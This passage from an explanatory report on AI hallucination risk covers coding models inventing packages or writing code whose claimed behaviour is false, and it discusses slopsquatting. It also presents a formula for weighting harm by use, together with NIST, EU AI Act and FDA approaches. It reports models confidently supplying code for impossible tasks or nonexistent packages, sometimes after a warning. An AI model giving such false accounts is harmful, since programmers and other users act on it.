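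Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did much better on mathematical impossibilities but improved less on invented software.

| Model size | Mathematical and logical impossibilities | Nonexistent software | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

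This fits the argument about facts without a pattern. A model can work out that a request breaks a known theorem, but it can't tell from the name "dotenv-vault-lite" that nobody has published a package called that. When asked to use it, 16 of the 17 models complied. Models accepted misspelt names only 14% of the time, because a misspelling resembles a real name.

The hallucination rate also varied with the wording of the request. It was 64% for requests phrased as routine work for internal documentation and 43% for those that began "I'm learning". Each request had only one wording, so the comparison is rough. The test also left out the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the results may not apply to them.

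About two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. In another 19%, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then supplied the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues count these hedged answers as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues prefer to count only confident errors, which would lower the rate on impossible requests from 54% to about 44%.

The models that hallucinated least were more likely to hedge when they did hallucinate. Hedged answers made up 29% of hallucinations for the three best models, but only 4% for two of the oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to stop because of it. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation across models was weak and the judge matched human labels for this behaviour only 67% of the time. A warning also helps only if someone reads it, and a programmer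 in a hurry may copy the code without reading the paragraph above it. Dasu and colleagues propose that coding tools withhold code whenever the model's own text expresses doubt.

### Invented code that fails and invented code that runs

| What the model wrote | Share of hallucinations | When the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| Code that breaks the rules of the language | 2% | At once |
| Code that installs, imports or calls something nonexistent | 47% | Before it runs, unless the name has since become real |
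| Code that runs but doesn't do what the model claims | 43% | When someone tests the claim, if ever |
| No code, only a false explanation or an empty answer | 8% | When someone reads it critically |

One request in the benchmark was for a program that counts the different items in a long data stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory. No program can do this for streams of arbitrary length. A model can still write code that runs and gives the right count on a short example, with a comment that its memory use is constant. The programmer may not discover the problem until months later, when the server runs out of memory.

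An invented package name is normally easy to spot, because the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker publishes malicious code as "dotenv-vault-lite", the installation succeeds and the programmer's computer runs it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. In the benchmark, the names came from the requests, whereas an attacker has to guess which names models will make up unprompted. Earlier research cited by Dasu and colleagues found that models often repeat the same invented names, which makes guessing easier.

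A coding tool can check that every package name exists in the registry before it shows the code. This check would not stop an attacker who has already registered the name, and it can let through a real package that does something else. For example, one model recommended "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. PyPI has a package of that name, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. It is safer to compare names with a list of packages that the programmer's team has approved.

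### What automatic checks change

Suppose programmers send the 17 models 100 of these impossible requests. On average, the models hallucinate on 54. Automatic checks could try to install the packages and compile the code in an isolated environment, where a malicious package can do no damage. These checks would stop about 26 of the 54 hallucinated responses. Of the rest, about 24 contain code that would run despite a false claim, and about 4 contain no code. The models' hallucination rate is still 54%, but only about 28 hallucinations reach the programmer unflagged. Tests of what the code does would catch some of the 24. If the tool sends the error message back to the model for another attempt, the finished code may also improve, but the model would still make the same mistakes on its first attempts.

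The voter in Arizona has no such check. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline, the voter learns of the error only when the county refuses the correction, if at all. A 12% rate of outdated and inaccurate answers about voting may therefore do more harm than a 54% rate on impossible programming requests.

Developers of public-information tools could build a partial substitute by having software compare every date in an answer with a table from the state election office, or every tax allowance with the tax authority's current figures, and block the answer if they differ. For questions that depend on a person's address, the tool can send the user to the official lookup page. ChatGPT already does this fairly reliably for polling places. In the States United test, 88.2% of its answers about polling places mentioned the state's election website, compared with 33.6% of its answers to other questions.

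Checking answers against a table of deadlines would have caught the Arizona error only if someone had updated the table when the law changed. This check would also miss omissions, such as an answer that leaves out a candidate or doesn't mention a signature check. To catch those, the software needs a list of what each answer must contain, like the ones researchers wrote for the election and finance tests, and someone has to keep that list current too.

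## Turning error rates into a risk judgement for each application

An assessor who has an error rate still has to judge how much harm it implies. The simplest way is to multiply the five factors of risk:

risk = N × e × u × a × s

Here N is the number of answers, e is the share of them that are false, u is the share of false answers that nobody notices, a is the share of unnoticed errors that someone acts on, and s is the average severity of the result.

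The table applies the formula to four imaginary tools that each give 1,000 answers, 50 of them false. One unit of severity is the harm to a pupil who learns one false fact. The inputs are made up, though the tutor's 85% matches the experiment in which learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. For simplicity, we assume people act on every error they miss.

| Tool | False (e) | Unnoticed (u) | Acted on (a) | Errors acted on | Severity (s) | Weighted total |
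|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story generator | 5% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tutor | 5% | 85% | 100% | 42.5 | 1 | 42.5 |
| Legal research tool, after citation checks | 5% | 10% | 100% | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Medication adviser | 5% | 50% | 100% | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |

The totals range from 0 to 2,500 even though all four tools have the same error rate. A legal error is 20 times as severe as a tutoring error here, but the lawyers catch 45 of the legal tool's 50 errors, so its total is only a little over twice the tutoring tool's.

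### Which input matters most

The formula is a product, so doubling any input doubles the total, but some inputs could plausibly vary more than others. This table changes one input at a time for the medication adviser, over ranges that are also invented.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Weighted total | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 250 to 25,000 | 100 |
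| Unnoticed | 50% | 5% to 90% | 250 to 4,500 | 18 |
| False | 5% | 2% to 10% | 1,000 to 5,000 | 5 |
| Acted on | 100% | 20% to 100% | 500 to 2,500 | 5 |
| Answers | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 1,250 to 5,000 | 4 |

The severity of an error matters most because people's estimates of it could differ by a factor of 100. The share of errors that go unnoticed matters next, and the tool's owner can reduce it, for example by having a pharmacist read each answer. The error rate matters much less.

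For a tutor, the number of answers may matter most. If 2,000 pupils each ask 30 questions, the total for those 60,000 answers is 2,550, slightly more than the medication adviser's total for 1,000 answers. A buyer choosing a tool can compare totals per 1,000 answers, but an inspector deciding which tools to examine needs totals for a whole year.

It also helps to find the severity at which the ranking changes. The legal tool, with an assigned severity of 20, would fall below the tutor if that figure were under 8.5, so reasonable people could rank those two either way. The medication adviser stays at the top unless its severity is under 4, which hardly anyone would argue for.

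### Where the formula misleads

Nobody can measure whether a lost legal argument is 20 times as bad as a false date in a pupil's notes. Doshi, who also set severity weights by hand, says they are a guide to relative severity, not calibrated estimates of harm. He intends his score for comparing models, not for deciding whether to release one. An assessor can ask several people, including some who would suffer the harm, to set the weights separately, and then check whether each set of weights gives the same ranking.

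The total also rises by the same amount whether 100 pupils each learn a false fact or one patient takes a wrong dose. Anyone who doesn't consider those harms equal can set a separate limit on severe errors, which applies however few minor errors there are.

An average or total can hide rare, severe errors. The medication adviser's 25 errors could each have a severity of 100, or 24 could be harmless and one, such as a fatal dose, could have a severity of 2,500. The total is the same in both cases. A test may also miss rare errors. One that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 300. Doshi found that the models he compared differed most among the answers with the highest risk scores. He also tested Phi-3-mini, a small model whose answers had an average risk score of 0.36, but the top tenth scored about 0.98 or more. It is safer to report severe errors separately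 and to look for them with questions designed to provoke them.

The factors also affect one another, since people may check a tool less carefully as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a new model cuts the legal tool's error rate from 5% to 1%, but the lawyers then check less carefully and miss 60% of the errors instead of 10%. The total rises from 100 to 120 despite the lower error rate.

Errors may also be most common where users are least able to notice them. Suppose an AI tutor answers 500 questions on familiar topics and 500 on obscure ones. On the familiar topics, 2% of the answers are wrong and students miss half of the errors. On the obscure topics, 8% are wrong and students miss every error. Multiplying the 1,000 answers by the average error rate (5%) and the average share of errors missed (75%) gives 37.5 missed errors, but the actual number is 5 + 40 = 45. Calculating the missed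 errors for each type of question separately and then adding them avoids this underestimate.

Two further kinds of harm don't fit the formula well. NIST warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations depend on one model and so fail together. If forty schools use the same tutor, the Canal Lamps Act could appear in all of them in the same week, whereas forty history teachers would probably make different mistakes. The error may also harm someone other than the user. Li, Yi and Chen mention a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and was told he had murdered his children. He knew at once that this was false, so the formula would score the error as zero, but an employer who asked about him might have believed it.

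### NIST's advice on confabulation

Official frameworks also base their assessments of AI on its use, though none of the three discussed here includes a formula like the one above. NIST considers confabulation, its word for hallucination, particularly relevant to open-ended requests for long answers and to fields that need expertise or depend heavily on context. It recommends special attention where a tool informs consequential decisions. Its example is a false summary of a patient's reports, which could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

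NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI sets no maximum error rate. It suggests using benchmark scores as a baseline when choosing a model, then measuring risk in the context where people will use the tool. It also recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision, check the sources the tool cites, and record which risks they could not measure and why. NIST advises against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. For example, a model that passes a professional licensing exam written for people may still be unreliable in that profession.

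NIST leaves the hardest judgement, how much risk to tolerate, to each organisation. It acknowledges that the scale of harm from confabulation is difficult to estimate, which is a fair reason not to set one limit for every use.

### The EU's classification by use

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to particular uses. It treats a system as "high-risk" if the system's intended use appears in a list called Annex III, or if the system is part of certain regulated products. Annex III covers four uses in education:

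- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating what students have learned, including to steer their further learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating in tests

A history tutor that only answers questions does not appear to be on this list. A tutor that marks pupils' answers and uses the marks to choose their next topic probably is, even if it runs on the same model and makes the same errors. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. A tutor that builds a record of each pupil's weaknesses may be profiling them.

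Likewise, a legal research tool is high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges interpret the law, but not if it is meant for lawyers preparing a case.

These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

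| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Tools already on the market before August 2026 must mark the text, sound and images they generate as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

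Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the December 2027 date applies to education, among other fields. High-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, except that those used by public authorities have until 2030 to comply. A state school may count as a public authority. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell there, which would include a British company selling tutoring software to EU schools.

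Schools and firms in the EU that use AI, whether or not it is high-risk, already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Before the 2026 amendments softened this duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

The Act sets no maximum error rate either. Makers of high-risk systems will have to declare how accurate those systems are and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act's high-risk categories are a poor substitute for a risk assessment, because an AI tutor that teaches false history to thousands of pupils could fall outside them. The duty to mark generated text doesn't help, since the mark shows only that a machine wrote the text, not whether it is true.

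### The FDA's two factors

The official method closest to the formula is in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover chatbots for patients, but its reasoning is useful for any application.

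A company starts with the question the model will help answer. It then describes the "context of use", which is the model's exact role and any other evidence the company will use alongside it. The risk depends on two ratings. "Model influence" is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how serious a wrong decision would be.

In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone who took it in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who can go home after their dose. Nothing else informs that choice and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's influence, the consequence of a mistake and the overall risk are all high.

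A model inspects images of every vial of Drug B to check its fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by other means, which reduces the model's influence to low and the overall risk to medium.

In the Drug B example, measuring a sample of vials can reveal that the model is misjudging a whole batch, but it will usually miss a single badly filled vial. Similarly, a teacher who reads a random sample of a tutor's conversations can discover that the tutor has started to invent laws, but she can't stop every invented law from reaching a pupil.

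Applied by analogy, the FDA's ratings separate the four imaginary tools in much the same way as the formula does.

| Tool | EU AI Act | Model influence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story generator | Not high-risk | High | Very low |
| Tutor | High-risk if it evaluates learning | High | Low |
| Legal research tool | High-risk if intended for judges | Low after citation checks | High |
| Medication adviser | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside approval | High if the patient uses it alone | High |

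The FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for higher-risk models but gives no figures. In July 2026 it still listed the guidance as a draft, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The agency is also seeking comments on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Later versions of the guidance may use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as the FDA (2026) now does following an executive order.

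### One general score or separate assessments

All three frameworks favour assessing each use separately, which takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, a test of 300 answers takes 50 hours, and a school that tested its AI tutor in ten subjects would need 500 hours. With a general benchmark, the school doesn't have to run any tests itself, and everyone can compare the same figures.

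A general score is also partly predictive, because models tend to improve in many subjects at once. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, improved by about the same amount on all three of OpenAI's sets of real prompts. An assessor with no time for testing would do better to pick a model with a high general score than one at random.

The prediction is less reliable for any particular subject. GPT-5.6 Luna improved far more on the high-stakes prompts than on the other two sets, and the best model in AA-Omniscience varied by domain. Language also matters, since the chatbots in the American election test were less accurate in Spanish.

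Even a perfect prediction of the error rate would leave the other four factors unknown. If a better model halved every imaginary tool's errors, the medication adviser's total would fall to 1,250 and the legal tool's to 50, so the adviser would still be 25 times as risky. A general score can help someone choose a model, but it isn't enough to decide whether to use one for medication advice.

The best compromise is to describe every application and test only some of them thoroughly. Writing down who uses a tool, what they do with its answers and who checks them takes an afternoon. For a story generator, that description and a general score may be enough. Under its draft, the FDA may likewise ask for minimal information about some low-risk models and much more about high-risk ones.

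Schools can also share the testing. If forty schools use the same version of an AI history tutor with pupils of the same age, one thorough test can serve them all. Each school should still check a few dozen answers to its own pupils' questions. Fifty answers without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 6%, but several errors would suggest that the shared result doesn't apply.

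### Setting a tolerable rate

An organisation can run the formula backwards. If R is the highest weighted total it will accept, the highest tolerable error rate is

e = R / (N × u × a × s)

Suppose the limit is 100 per 1,000 answers for every tool.

| Tool | Highest tolerable error rate | Answers needed to show it, if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 11.8% | About 25 |
| Legal tool, lawyers miss 10% of errors | 5% | About 60 |
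| Legal tool, lawyers miss 80% of errors | 0.6% | About 480 |
| Medication adviser | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

Setting the limit requires judgement. NIST observes that harm presumes a baseline situation that the tool makes worse. For a tutoring tool, the baseline might be a textbook, or a free chatbot that pupils would use anyway. The formula also leaves out benefits, so a school might accept a higher total from a tool that teaches pupils a lot than from one that only saves paper.

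The organisation should set the limit before it sees the test results, and compare it with the upper end of the confidence interval rather than with the estimate. In the earlier made-up test, the school's history tutor had an overall error rate of 8.4%. With 100 questions of each type, the interval runs from roughly 6% to 11%, so the tutor just passes if the limit is 11.8%.

The result looks worse when broken down by type of question, because the error rates for questions about local details (20%) and questions with false premises (30%) both exceed the limit. The school could allow the tutor for textbook topics, have it refer local questions to a teacher, and ask the supplier to fix how it handles false premises before pupils rely on it for revision.

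### Choosing checks

Each check lowers a particular input in the formula, and each has its own weakness.

| Check | Input it lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | False answers | The documents may be wrong, missing or out of date |
| Abstention threshold | False answers | The tool also withholds correct answers |
| Software that compares cases, dates or doses with a trusted list | Unnoticed errors | It finds only errors that the list covers |
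| Human review | Unnoticed errors | It takes time, and reviewers may stop paying attention |
| A step in which the user confirms the answer elsewhere before acting | Errors acted on | Users may skip it |

Retrieval is a sensible first choice where a small, well-kept set of documents answers most questions, as with a school's syllabus or a hospital's drug list. The assessor should test the tool with questions that the documents don't cover, to see whether it reports that it found no answer or generates one from its training data.

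Refusing to answer can also do harm, so abstention needs more care. Suppose the medication adviser's developer raises the confidence threshold, so that the tool declines 400 of its 1,000 questions and gives 10 false answers instead of 50. It avoids 40 false answers but withholds 360 correct ones. The harm from false answers falls from 2,500 to 500 (10 × 50% × 100).

The total also depends on what happens to the 400 people who got no answer. If 5% of them go without a medicine they need, and each case has a severity of 100, the refusals add 400 × 5% × 100 = 2,000. This brings the total back to 2,500, the same as before the change. If the tool connects people to a pharmacist when it declines, and only 1% go without, the refusals add only 400 and the total is 900. An assessor should therefore find out what users do after a refusal, including whether they put the same question to a general chatbot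 with fewer safeguards.

The confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L) assumes that a refusal costs nothing. If each refusal costs r points, the tool should answer whenever its confidence is above

t = (L − r)/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 90% when refusals carry no penalty and 70% when each refusal loses 2 points. The refusal penalty, r, is close to zero for a pupil who can open a textbook. It is higher for someone who needs help at night when the pharmacy is closed, but for dangerous drugs the wrong-answer penalty, L, is also higher, which raises the threshold again.

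### Reviewers who stop checking

Human review can become less effective without anyone noticing. NIST calls excessive deference to machines "automation bias" and lists confabulation among the risks it can make worse. As a model improves, reviewers also find fewer errors for the same amount of work, which gives them a reason to check less carefully. Suppose lawyers spend six minutes checking each answer, or 100 hours for 1,000 answers. If 50 answers are false and they catch 45, each catch takes about 2.2 hours. If a better model makes only five errors and they catch 4.5 on average, each catch takes about 22 hours, and the firm may soon question whether the checking is worth the time.

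Having lawyers check the output may still be worthwhile if one missed error could lose a case. The firm can reduce the time this takes by using software to confirm that every cited case exists, so the lawyers only have to check whether each case supports the argument.

An organisation can test whether reviewers are still checking by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A law firm could add 50 false statements to drafts over a few months, keep a list of them, and check each draft before it leaves the office to remove any that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 45, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, so they should include misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

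Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of automation bias. That seems worth doing, but people who know about the bias may still not check outputs carefully. Planting errors in the outputs and counting how many they catch measures their attention directly.

### Measuring the residual risk

Residual risk is what remains after all the checks. Multiplying the miss rates of separate checks will usually understate it. If software misses 20% of a legal tool's errors and lawyers miss 10%, multiplying gives an estimate that 2% get past both. But both may struggle with the same misdescribed cases. In the worst case, the software misses everything the lawyers miss, and 10% of the errors get through.

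A better test runs the questions through the whole process, with retrieval, abstention and reviewers working as they normally would, and counts the false answers that reach someone who would act on them. Under NIST's framework, which applies the same standard, an organisation has to show that the residual risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely when used beyond the limits of its knowledge.

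This takes a large test, because good checks leave few errors to count. If five false answers out of 1,000 get through, the rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. With a severity of 20, the legal tool's weighted total could be from about 32 to 233. The estimate of 100 is exactly at the limit, but the range extends well above it, so the test doesn't show that the tool meets the limit. The firm could test more answers, tighten the checks or use the tool only for work where an error would do less harm.

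### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a tool, with one set of documents and one group of users. NIST recommends reassessing the risks when someone adapts a model to a new field, and monitoring for uses that the first assessment did not cover. The FDA warns that a model's performance can change when new data differ from its training data.

| What has changed | What to test again |
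|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its settings | The full set of questions, plus some new ones |
| The documents it searches, or the rules they describe | Questions whose answers have changed, and questions that only the old documents answered |
| The users | Whether they notice errors, and what they do with the answers |
| The reviewers or their workload | The share of planted errors that they catch |

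A change of users is easy to overlook because the tool stays the same. If a school buys an AI history tutor for 17-year-olds and later gives it to 11-year-olds, the error rate on a fixed set of questions won't change. But the younger pupils may notice fewer errors and ask different questions, so both the risk and the error rate in actual use could rise.

After a model update, the assessor can run both versions on the same questions and compare only the answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Suppose that out of 300 questions, the new version corrects 14 of the old version's errors and makes 4 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably more accurate overall. The assessor still needs to read each of the four new errors, because one wrong dose could do more harm than correcting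 14 dates prevents.

Suppliers sometimes update a model without telling customers, so an organisation should also repeat a small test regularly, perhaps every month, and keep a record of errors and near misses between tests. NIST advises having a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. For the history tutor, the plan could name the teacher who can switch it off, the number of serious errors that would justify doing so, and what pupils will use for revision in the meantime.
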